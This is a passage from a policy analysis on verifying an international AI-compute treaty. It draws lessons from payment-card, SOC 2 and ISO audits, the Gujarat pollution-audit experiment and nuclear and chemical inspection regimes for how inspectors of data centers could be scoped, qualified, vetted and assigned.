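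Inspectors cannot safely stop at the edge of the campus either. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centers at different locations with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can work on the same model almost in real time. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the cables off site, much as a payment-card assessor has to follow connections to a company's business partners.

Segmentation is also weaker evidence about training than it is about card data. A working firewall keeps card numbers on one side, but a training run can be moved past it on disk drives. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and even with the extra data needed to resume training, a checkpoint could fit on a few drives. The host could train in hall C for a month, carry the drives to another site and continue. Sealed ducts would show that the two halls were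 not working together over a network, but limiting the run would require adding up the chip-hours in both halls. Segmentation hardly matters for a cap on the number of accelerators, because inspectors can add up the counts whether or not the machines are connected.

### Facilities that nobody declared

None of the four schemes includes a search for facilities the client has not disclosed. PCI DSS comes closest because it requires companies to look for card data outside the environment they have declared. But companies search only systems they know about and have admitted to owning. An assessor has no authority to search a warehouse that belongs, on paper, to someone else.

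Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha research center while Iraq carried out secret weapons work in other buildings on the same site, where inspectors had no routine right to look. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which dates from 1997 and which states can sign on top of their ordinary agreements, is largely a response. It requires states to describe every building on a nuclear site and lets inspectors visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. An AI treaty should at least define a site as everything inside the fence, so that inspectors are not confined to declared buildings.

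Finding an undeclared site elsewhere in the country is harder, and Baker and colleagues extend the problem to large collections of chips scattered among many places. Satellite images can provide clues. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists features that analysts can recognize from above: very large buildings with flat, pale roofs, rows of backup generators, electrical substations, and clusters of cooling towers with big circular fans. Most of these are visible in commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. In its two case studies, a Khazna data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the study found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and the images, which is a good reason to check official timelines independently even when nobody is hiding the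 site.

The accelerators are hidden indoors, and a hall can look like a warehouse if its other equipment is out of sight. In hot countries the substation may be indoors too. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. But a site just under 50 megawatts could run about 26,000 accelerators, assuming each server of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts and a third of the site's power goes to cooling and everything else. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites could pool 5,000 chips, which would need only about 6.4 megawatts to run the servers, before cooling.

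Supply records can show how many accelerators are missing, but not where they are. Suppose that foreign manufacturers have sold a country 600,000 accelerators, its declared sites hold 560,000, and it can prove that it destroyed 15,000. Inspectors then know that 25,000 are missing, but not whether they are still in the country or smugglers took them abroad. Satellite images might show thirty buildings that could hold them. Power-company data, informants and intelligence agencies could shorten the list, but inspectors would still have to go inside the remaining buildings.

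Inspecting undeclared sites requires a right to request challenge inspections, which no commercial auditor has. States may not use that right even if a treaty grants it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but no state did so in the convention's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, may expose the intelligence behind it, and is embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could make requests routine by giving each side a few visits a year that it could use without stating a suspicion.

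### Reasons to keep the scope narrow

A government is more likely to agree to inspections of six large AI sites than of every server room in the country, including those of its hospitals, banks and army. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly so that inspectors leave smaller projects alone. They treat this limit as protection against abuse, since an unrestrained verification system could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A short list also lets a small inspectorate examine each site thoroughly instead of spending time at irrelevant ones.

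Companies have an incentive to reduce the scope of their PCI DSS assessments. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that segmentation can lower the cost of an assessment and reduce risk by consolidating card data in fewer places that are easier to control. A treaty could create a similar incentive. A host that moved its accelerators into a few halls would face fewer visits, and inspectors would have fewer entrances to monitor.

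A host that wants to cheat on a treaty can put the violation in whatever the audit excludes. Similarly, the Council warns that attackers often breach companies through systems the companies had judged out of scope. If a treaty exempted sites with fewer than 1,000 accelerators, a host could spread 5,000 across six exempt sites. With a threshold of 100, it would need 51 sites, and would have to hide the purchases, power connections and staff of all of them. The lower threshold is much safer, but it would bring many universities and ordinary companies under the treaty.

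A better compromise is probably to limit what inspectors may check rather than where they may go. At a large declared site, they could use the full set of counts, seals and meters. Anywhere else, they could check only whether the building holds more accelerators than the treaty allows, and managed access would let the host conceal everything else. If a suspicious hall turned out to be full of disk drives, the visit might take an hour and reveal little except that the hall is used for data storage.

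## Qualifying and screening auditors

An inspection with a wide scope achieves little if the inspectors can't tell a genuine accelerator from a dummy, and a host will resist admitting inspectors it thinks are spies. Commercial schemes mostly address competence, by testing what auditors know and removing those who do poor work. A company that distrusts an auditor can hire another, but a state under a treaty can't choose its inspectors, so arms control agreements often let it refuse individuals by name.

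### How payment-card assessors qualify

PCI DSS has the most detailed rules of the four schemes. The PCI Security Standards Council approves the assessment firm first and then each of its assessors. The firm needs at least a year of experience in security audits, or three separate audits, and two references from recent clients. An assessor needs a year's experience in each of five fields: application security, information systems security, network security, IT security auditing, and the assessment or management of security risks. The years can overlap, so one varied job could cover all five. The assessor must also hold two professional certificates, one in information security and one in auditing.

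Those rules come from the 2021 edition. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Updates Made to Qualified Security Assessor Program* (2023), version 4.1 made only minor changes, such as recommending that firms write down how they choose samples.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) Qualification* describes the examinations that come next. Candidates take an online course with a 40-question test, followed by a two-day class and a closed-book exam of 60 multiple-choice questions in 90 minutes. They need 45 correct answers (75%) to pass. Assessors must requalify every 12 months with a 50-question exam, taken remotely and without supervision. The Council gave more than 7,000 exams across all its programs in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

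Beginners can join as associates, who assist but don't lead. Each works under a mentor who has held the qualification for at least three years and has led assessments for three different clients in that time. A mentor can have at most three associates.

The assessor's employer carries out the background check. It verifies any aliases and searches at least five years of criminal records. It repeats the check every year as far as local law allows. A felony automatically disqualifies a candidate, but a minor offense does not. The Council can ask to see the results.

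A firm is approved only for named regions or countries and pays a separate fee for each. For work elsewhere, it may have to bring in a firm approved there.

The Council can audit an assessment firm at any time and visit its offices at the firm's expense. It reads redacted copies of the firm's reports and the work papers behind them. A firm that falls short may get a chance to improve. During that time it can usually keep working, but its entry on the Council's public list turns red and is labeled "In Remediation". A firm that refuses remediation or fails it loses its approval and cannot reapply for two years. Individual assessors can also lose their approval, for instance by sending someone else to take the exam.

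### Accountants and their peers

The basic qualification for a SOC 2 auditor is a certified public accountant license. US states issue the license to people who pass a national exam and meet education and experience requirements. Since 2024, candidates have chosen one of three specialist exam sections, only one of which focuses on information systems. An accountant can therefore be licensed without studying server security, so firms have to add specialists to the team.

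The license is fairly weak evidence of the quality of a firm's SOC 2 work, so the profession also relies on peer review, in which accountants from outside the firm examine it. According to the AICPA (2025), a firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrolls, and later ones come every three years. Reviewers interview staff, look at training records, and read the files of a cross-section of engagements, with more attention to risky ones. They have to include SOC 2 examinations if the firm does any, because the AICPA lists these as "must select" engagements.

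A firm that gets a poor grade usually has to take corrective action, such as sending staff on courses, showing that they hold valid licenses, or paying an approved outsider to check its reports before it issues them. The AICPA can expel a firm that doesn't cooperate, and it publishes expulsions.

Peer reviewers choose engagements from a list that the firm supplies, so, like inspectors relying on a host's register, they can miss anything left off it. The AICPA treats an omission as a failure to cooperate. If it discovers a serious one, it withdraws its acceptance of the review, and a hearing panel decides whether to expel the firm. A firm that reports the omission first avoids the hearing and gets about 90 days to submit a new review. A treaty could similarly reduce the penalty for hosts that declare a forgotten hall before anyone else finds it.

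Peer review has recently become harder because some firms rely too heavily on software platforms. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes such firms producing SOC 2 reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough to detect this. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, reviewers may now pull several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. In some cases a subject expert then rechecks the reviewer's conclusions.

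Whoever reviews treaty inspectors should compare several reports from the same inspector. An inspector who has stopped looking carefully will probably write the same report for every data hall, and each copy might look fine alone.

### Approving the certifier

For ISO/IEC 27001 certification, a national accreditation body assesses the certification body, which selects and supervises the auditors who examine the client. ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024) adds security-specific rules to a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The certification body must use a compulsory annex of knowledge and skills to determine what its auditors need to know, and then demonstrate that they know it. The accreditation body reviews the certification body's procedures and files and sends assessors to observe some audits.

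Unlike in the card industry, no outside body examines every auditor. This makes the system much cheaper to run across many countries, but a certificate is only as reliable as the accreditation body at the top. A certifier can operate without accreditation, and a customer who doesn't look for the accreditation mark may not notice. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor's certificate as one of an assessor's two qualifications only if an accredited body issued it.

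The Tier scheme has no such chain, because the Uptime Institute certifies buildings against its own standard. It trains outside engineers to design buildings to that standard, but only its own engineers can certify them. This probably makes certification more consistent, since the people who interpret a requirement can ask the people who wrote it. But no outside body can disqualify a careless Uptime engineer. Both owning the standard and issuing the certifications also affects the institute's independence, which depends on who pays whom.

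The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, are organized more like Uptime than like the ISO system, because each recruits, trains and sends its own inspectors. Unlike with Uptime, member states supervise each organization through a governing board or council, to which a government can bring doubts about the inspectors.

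### Who would send treaty inspectors, and what they would earn

Past treaties suggest that the choice of inspector depends largely on how many states take part. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral agreements the parties nearly always inspected each other, while international bodies handled almost half of the mechanisms in multilateral ones.

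They explain that two countries can manage mutual inspections but hundreds can't easily coordinate them, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The evidence is only an association across a fairly small number of treaties, and a treaty with several mechanisms is counted several times. Still, the explanation is plausible. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would probably use each side's own inspectors, and a broad one would probably need an international organization. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new one modeled on the OPCW.

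Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each government chose its own team, and the other side could assume that whatever the team noticed would reach an intelligence agency. By contrast, inspectors who work for an international organization owe their duty to that organization. The founding treaties of the IAEA and the OPCW forbid staff to take instructions from any government. They make efficiency, competence and integrity the main considerations in hiring, and also ask for staff from a wide range of countries.

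Hiring inspectors is likely to be harder for AI than for nuclear or chemical treaties. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the leading companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than these engineers do. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years.

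The pay comparison is fair for only some of the work, though, because much of what inspectors would do in a data center doesn't require the skill to train a frontier model.

| Task | Who could do it | How hard they would be to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Count accelerators, check seals and registers | Data-center technicians, auditors | Not very |
| Trace power feeds, install and read meters | Electrical engineers | Fairly hard while companies are building so many data centers |
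| Authenticate chips and firmware | Hardware security specialists | Hard |
| Judge what a declared workload really was | Machine learning engineers | Very hard at present inspectorate salaries |

A treaty that capped the number of accelerators could therefore start with people much like today's commercial auditors, but one that regulated training runs would need at least a few people from the last row. The organization could pay them far more than their colleagues, or governments could lend them for a year or two, but engineers on loan would still consider the interests of their old employer, and perhaps their next one.

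The duty of confidentiality is especially important for treaty inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. Five years would outlast most secrets about training methods, since the field changes quickly, but the layout of a power supply could stay sensitive for decades. Confidentiality is also harder to enforce against treaty inspectors than against commercial auditors. A client can sue an assessment firm that leaks, and the PCI Security Standards Council requires such firms to carry insurance. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, however, gives inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats and protects their papers from search. The head of the OPCW, not the host country, can waive an inspector's immunity from the courts.

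### Which commercial rules would still work

Exams would also work well for treaty inspectors, but a multiple-choice exam would test the wrong thing. Candidates could instead spend a day inspecting a practice data hall where the examiners had swapped some accelerators for dummies, duplicated a few serial numbers and connected an extra power feed. If engineers from both sides designed the exercise, the host would find it hard to argue later that an inspector who passed was incompetent.

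Yearly requalification also suits AI better than the arms control practice of leaving procedures unchanged. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A peer review every three years would be too infrequent to be the only check.

The rule on experience could not apply at first, because nobody has yet inspected a data center under an AI treaty. The first inspectors would have to come from related fields, such as commercial auditing, export-control enforcement and nuclear safeguards. The mentoring rule would be easy to copy after a few years.

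A team from a third country could usefully review the inspectors' work by reading a sample of inspection files and repeating some of the counts. But each reviewer would also learn the host's secrets, so the reviewers should read the files where the inspectors left them, ideally in the host country.

The commercial rules for removing auditors need more changes before a treaty could use them. The PCI Security Standards Council considers client complaints when it decides whether to renew an assessor's approval. Under a treaty, the host takes the place of the client, and it will complain most about inspectors who find problems. The inspectorate should investigate these complaints but require evidence beyond the host's word. It should probably also not copy the council's public list, which marks some assessors in red, because a host could use a label like "In Remediation" to dismiss an accurate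 report.

Criminal-record checks do much less to protect a host state from spies. They identify people with convictions, and a competent intelligence service would send someone with a clean record. The inspector's own employer also runs the check, and if that employer is a rival government, it may already know that the inspector is a spy. In 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government, which criminal-record checks would not have prevented.

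Background checks on inspectors would be useful under a treaty because the host may try to corrupt them. Someone with a fraud conviction or heavy debts is easier to bribe or blackmail. The PCI rules mention credit history as something an employer might check. A treaty should keep these checks to reduce the risk of corruption.

To guard against spying, the host has to limit what any inspector can do. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can examine the team's equipment on arrival and exclude anything that doesn't match the approved description. It can also have its own staff escort the inspectors, as long as the escorts don't cause delays. Inspectors may not operate the facility themselves and have to ask the host's staff to do it. These rules are much more reliable than vetting because they don't depend on correctly judging an inspector's loyalty.

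### A state's right to refuse an inspector

The host may still want to keep particular people out. The OPCW sends each member state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days to object and need not give a reason. If it doesn't object, the inspector is approved. It can also object later, but that objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that inspection team.

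The IAEA's usual agreement with a state requires the state's consent to each inspector. If the state objects, the agency proposes someone else. When repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its Board of Governors.

For challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention also bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from joining the team, although the requesting state can usually send an observer. A similar rule for AI would shrink the pool of qualified inspectors. If the United States asked for an inspection in China, the team could include no Americans or Chinese, and those two countries have a large share of the world's AI engineers. The team would have to rely on specialists from elsewhere, such as Britain, Canada, South Korea or Taiwan, and China would certainly object to Taiwanese inspectors.

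A veto can also remove the best inspectors, and Iran has used it that way. In 2010 it rejected two inspectors who had recently worked in the country, saying their reports were incorrect (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors*, 2010). The IAEA's head at the time expressed full confidence in them.

In September 2023 Iran went much further. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, wrote that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, who had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He condemned the step but acknowledged that the agreement "formally permitted" it. A diplomat in Vienna told reporters that Iran had excluded all the French and German inspectors, and that there were already no Americans or Britons (Dawn, 2023). If that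 is right, Iran chose them at least partly by nationality. Two months later Grossi still called the removal a "very serious blow" (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023).

An AI treaty would be more exposed to selective refusal of inspectors because it would have fewer experts to lose. Suppose an inspectorate proposes 60 people, six of whom can authenticate an accelerator. The host could refuse those six and accept the other 54. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to accept enough inspectors to allow for availability and rotation, and 54 would probably satisfy a rule based only on numbers. The treaty should instead set a minimum for each skill, such as four chip specialists, and let a refusal take effect only after the host has accepted a replacement with the same qualification.

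It could also allow each state a fixed number of refusals per year without explanation, much as lawyers in some American trials can dismiss a few jurors. Beyond that number, the host would have to persuade a neutral panel. A host with real evidence of spying might not want to show it, because doing so could reveal how its counterintelligence service works. A reasonably generous number of free refusals would reduce that problem, provided the minimum for each skill was still met.

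These limits help only while the host wants inspections to continue. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, Iran stopped arguing about individual inspectors and refused all access to the sites, as Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026) reported in June. In November Iran rejected unlimited inspections while it remained under military threat, and its ambassador to the agency said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). A state that feels threatened may prefer to refuse everyone, so letting it veto a few people can be worthwhile if that preserves access.

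An expert whom the host state rejects could still help with an inspection from headquarters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a rejected inspector may not take part in verification on that state's territory, but inspectors in the country have the right to contact headquarters throughout their visit. An AI treaty could state explicitly that rejected specialists may advise from there. An inspector in the data center could then describe a suspicious circuit board to a rejected specialist. The host would want to control any photographs that left the building, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on what the inspector could send.

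## Choosing and paying the auditor

An ordinary audit client picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else next year, which gives it much more control than a state that can veto a few inspectors. The people who rely on the report usually have no say in these decisions. If an accounting firm charges $40,000 a year for a SOC 2 examination and expects to keep the client for five years, a harsh opinion in the first year puts $160,000 of future fees at risk, and the firm earns nothing extra for writing it.

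Auditors have reasons to be strict. They can lose their licenses, their clients' customers can sue them, and a report from a firm with a bad reputation is worth little. But the client sees a harsh opinion immediately, while a lenient one usually comes to light only if something goes wrong and someone investigates. An auditor can often keep a client happy without lying, by accepting a weak explanation.

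An operator can't shop around for a Tier award because only the Uptime Institute grants them. But the institute earns fees from the operators it certifies, so it could relax its standard if too many customers failed.

### What the independence rules forbid

The PCI Security Standards Council bars assessment firms from assessing any company that they control, that controls them, that has the same owner, or in which they hold any investment. Firms may not give or accept gifts to win work. Their assessors must declare possible conflicts of interest in writing when they join and every year after.

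Many of these firms also sell security products, and the rules on this mostly require disclosure. If the client uses a firewall, an encryption tool or a logging system that the assessor's firm made, owns, configured or manages, the assessor must disclose this in the Report on Compliance. A firm that recommends its own product to fix a problem must also mention alternatives. An assessor may therefore evaluate a firewall that colleagues installed, as long as this is disclosed in the report.

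Certification bodies face a stricter rule on advice. They may not certify a management system they helped set up within the previous two years.

Accountants must be independent of the client to do a SOC 2 examination. They have to identify threats to their independence, judge how serious these are, apply safeguards, and turn the work down if the safeguards aren't enough. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April 2026, applies this to a newer problem, software vendors that help companies prepare for SOC 2 and then introduce them to an auditor. The accountant has to set the examination fee, so a vendor that sells a package with a fixed audit price may impair the accountant's independence. Depending on one vendor for most new clients is also a threat, as are deadlines the vendor imposes. The AICPA has also revised its independence rules for attestation work, effective 15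 June 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Professional ethics*.

These rules remove the other ties between client and auditor but still let the client choose and pay the auditor.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software for getting through SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar audits quickly. On 19 March 2026 an anonymous writer who works for a former client accused it of faking these audits. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, which the audit firms then signed. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers say these conclusions were in draft reports before the clients had submitted any evidence.

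The accusers worked from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to customers' reports. According to a summary quoted in the forum thread *Delve removed from Y Combinator*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contain identical text. Some repetition is normal, because accountants use standard wording for their opinions and the criteria are the same for everyone. Identical descriptions of what the auditor tested and found would be much harder to explain innocently.

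According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked the writer's company for $15,000. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000, including an ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour security test. At $30 an hour, the security test alone would have used up the fee. If the account is accurate, the customer could have guessed that nobody would do all that work.

Delve denies the allegations. It said that it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors issue the final reports, according to a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve also said its templates are starting points and customers may choose their own auditor. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of clients had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months. Both claims about auditor choice could be true, since a customer in a hurry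 will probably take whichever auditor the vendor suggests.

In a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The article also reported that Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". The removal is a sign of how an investor saw the dispute, but it is not a finding of fraud.

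The legal position was still unsettled in the spring. On 11 May the law firm Jackson Lewis was still referring to allegations in *The Delve Scandal* (2026), and Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that they remained unproven. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, is less careful and blames fraudulent audits for a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers. But the class action it describes, filed in California on 1 April, accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security. A ruling on that claim would not necessarily establish whether anyone had faked a report.

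The accounting profession was worried about such reports before the Delve posts. In February, *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, described vendors that promised reports within weeks or hours and passed the work to networks of accounting firms, many of them small. One experienced examiner said that any five reports from such a source would differ only in the client's logo. The people quoted mostly work for established firms that lose business to these vendors, so they have a stake in the argument, but the AICPA's later steps suggest that it took the problem seriously. It told peer reviewers to compare several SOC 2 files. In May the Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA also planned to begin contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews at firms that do this work on 1 June, and that it was considering a "SOC Quality Center" to identify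 better firms. Neither the April article nor the May one names Delve.

The arrangement Delve worked in is risky, whatever the truth about the company. The client wants a clean report, the vendor has sold one, and the auditor wants the vendor's next referral, so none of them gains from finding a problem. A host state could recreate this by having a contractor prepare the files for every inspection. Treaty inspectors should therefore draft their own tests and record their raw counts before anyone writes a conclusion.

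### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from Indian factories. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. On paper, an audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, less than a proper one would have cost at most plants, and some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

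Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
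- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers had the same colleges also check some of the ordinary plants without warning their auditors. In 29% of cases there, auditors had reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average,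 and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, improved most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found that it told the truth more often when the plant had not hired it. So the gain did not come just from honest firms replacing dishonest ones, which suggests that checking auditors' character and qualifications is not enough.

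The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all four together. Duflo and colleagues do offer some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings. And if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work even when someone repeats a few of the measurements.

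### How far the Gujarat result reaches

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The plants they studied were small or medium-sized, and most made textiles. The regulator had power over both owners and auditors and could have a plant's electricity cut off. A plant owner could offer an auditor money but could not arrest the auditor's staff, listen to their phone calls or cancel their visas. Under a treaty, the party that might be cheating is a government, which could do all of these things, and no regulator has power over it.

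The repeat checks also worked because the colleges were honest, or at least had no stake in the result. A state willing to corrupt one inspection team would also try to corrupt the team that repeats the inspection.

Repeat checks should work better for accelerators than for pollution in one respect. Pollution changes from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings. Two counts of serial numbers in a sealed hall should match exactly, so even a small difference would need an explanation. If a second team repeats a random 20% of counts, an inspector who falsifies one count has a 20% chance of having it repeated, and one who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The hall would have to stay sealed between the two counts, or the host could attribute a difference to machines having been moved.

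Readings clustered just under the limit would be a less useful warning under a treaty, because honest operators would also have reason to stay below it. If the treaty required extra monitoring above 10,000 accelerators, for example, they too would build halls of 9,900.

About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the new system did not significantly change that share. Better incentives for auditors do not solve the problem of a host that refuses the audit.

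### Three ways to assign treaty inspectors

A treaty could let the host hire a firm from a certified list, have an international body assign one, or let the other state send its own people.

| | Host hires a firm | International body assigns a firm | Other state sends a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the inspectors | The host | The international body | The sending state, subject to the host's veto |
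| Source of money | A fee from the host | A common fund | The sending state's budget |
| Likely direction of bias | Towards a clean report | Towards the firm's other clients or the fund's largest contributors | Towards whatever the sending government wants to hear |
| Best check | Someone else repeats the work | A second firm repeats some counts | Evidence that both sides collect and sign |

Hiring a firm would be the quickest option to set up, because the firms exist, already know many of the sites and could start with ordinary contracts. It would also keep foreign officials out of the building. But a list of certified firms gives little protection if the host chooses from it. If one firm in twenty would sign a false report, a deceptive host will look for that one. If somebody else draws a firm at random for each visit, the host gets a bad one 5% of the time, and gets one on two visits in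 a row once in 400 times.

The host can also intimidate a private firm in ways that a commercial client can't. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for investors, and detained five of its Chinese employees. An audit firm with staff in the host country would consider their safety before it reported a violation. Reports from a firm that the host hires could still help inspectors prepare, much as a company's internal audit helps an outside auditor, but a rival state would be unwise to rely on them alone.

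An international body that assigns the firms would be closest to the Gujarat reform. The host could still pay, provided it can't change the amount after seeing the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way for the destruction of declared weapons. The state that owns them normally pays for the verification, and the OPCW decides which inspectors to send. If a common fund pays instead, a large contributor could withhold its dues after an unwelcome finding. States could reduce that risk by paying several years in advance.

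A more difficult problem is that inspecting firms may also earn money from the host's companies through other work. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for a few hundred plants, but perhaps only a handful of firms could inspect a large AI data center competently, and most of them would already work for the few companies that own such sites. A firm that earns $300,000 from a treaty inspection and $20 million a year from the host's cloud companies still depends on the host. The card industry's investment ban doesn't cover this, because the firm owns no shares in those companies. A treaty would need to cap the income that an inspecting firm and its affiliates may earn from the host's companies, and require them to wait before taking on new work there. If too few firms could meet those conditions, the treaty body would have to employ its own inspectors, as the IAEA and the OPCW do.

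Inspectors from the other state owe the host nothing and have the strongest reason to search hard, which helps explain why states in bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other. But other countries may not believe them. In March 2003 the IAEA told the United Nations Security Council that documents the United States had given the agency about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Even a true report of cheating would face the same suspicion if it came only from a rival just before a crisis.

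### When the inspector has a country

Commercial independence rules cover shares, gifts, jobs and products but not citizenship, since a Danish assessor has no national interest in whether a French shop protects its customers' card numbers. Under an AI treaty, nationality would be the most important conflict of interest, and the usual remedies don't work on it. Inspectors can't give up their country as easily as assessors can sell shares in a client, because their families live there and its government may control their next jobs and pensions. Disclosure doesn't help either, because everyone already knows the inspector's nationality.

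A treaty inspector's bias can also go in either direction. Auditors who want to keep a client lean towards leniency, so the checks in Gujarat mainly had to catch readings that were too low. An inspector's government might want to find a violation, perhaps to justify leaving the treaty, or it might prefer not to find one because the host is an ally or a trade deal is close. Repeat checks and pay for accuracy would have to penalize a false alarm as much as a missed violation.

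One way to handle inspectors' loyalties is to staff each team with members from both rival states, or from states friendly to each, so that neither side could invent or suppress a result without the other noticing. Brazil and Argentina have done something similar since the early 1990s. Their joint nuclear agency sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA, a neutral organization, also inspects both countries and can compare the results.

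Mixed teams have done badly where their members had to agree on a judgment. The 1953 Korean armistice set up a commission of Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to check that neither side was bringing in new weapons. Each side chose two of the countries. The two pairs quarrelled over what their teams could see and what it meant, and in 1956 the American-led command ended the inspections in the South, saying that the North had obstructed inspections.

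The difference probably lies in what the inspectors have to agree on. Two inspectors who distrust each other can settle a disagreement about an accelerator's serial number by reading it again. They would find it harder to agree on whether a workload looks like a disguised training run, or whether the host's reason for closing a corridor is genuine. Paired teams would therefore suit a cap on the number of accelerators much better than a rule about what the accelerators compute.

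Pairing also brings risks. A member friendly to the host could warn it which cabinets the team plans to open, which is another reason to draw the sample on the spot. Pairing doubles the number of governments that learn the host's secrets, unless one member of each pair comes from the host.

A treaty could let either inspector record a dissent, with the evidence for it, instead of requiring a joint conclusion. A third inspector from a country that both sides accept would then repeat only the disputed count. If the two sides could not agree on a country, they could each name five and take turns striking names from the other's list until one remained.

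## Timing, findings and levels of assurance

No matter how a treaty chooses its inspectors, their report covers only a limited period, and the host can change what its machines are doing an hour after the inspectors leave. Commercial auditors accept long gaps between visits because locks, staff and procedures change slowly and few clients plan to deceive them.

### The commercial calendars

A SOC 2 Type 2 examination covers a period of up to a year, but the accountant may spend only a few days of it on site. If the period ends on 30 September and the accountant signs in late November, a customer who reads the report the following August relies on evidence more than ten months old. Companies often cover this gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. No accountant checks the letter, and treaty inspectors should give no weight to a similar one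 from a host.

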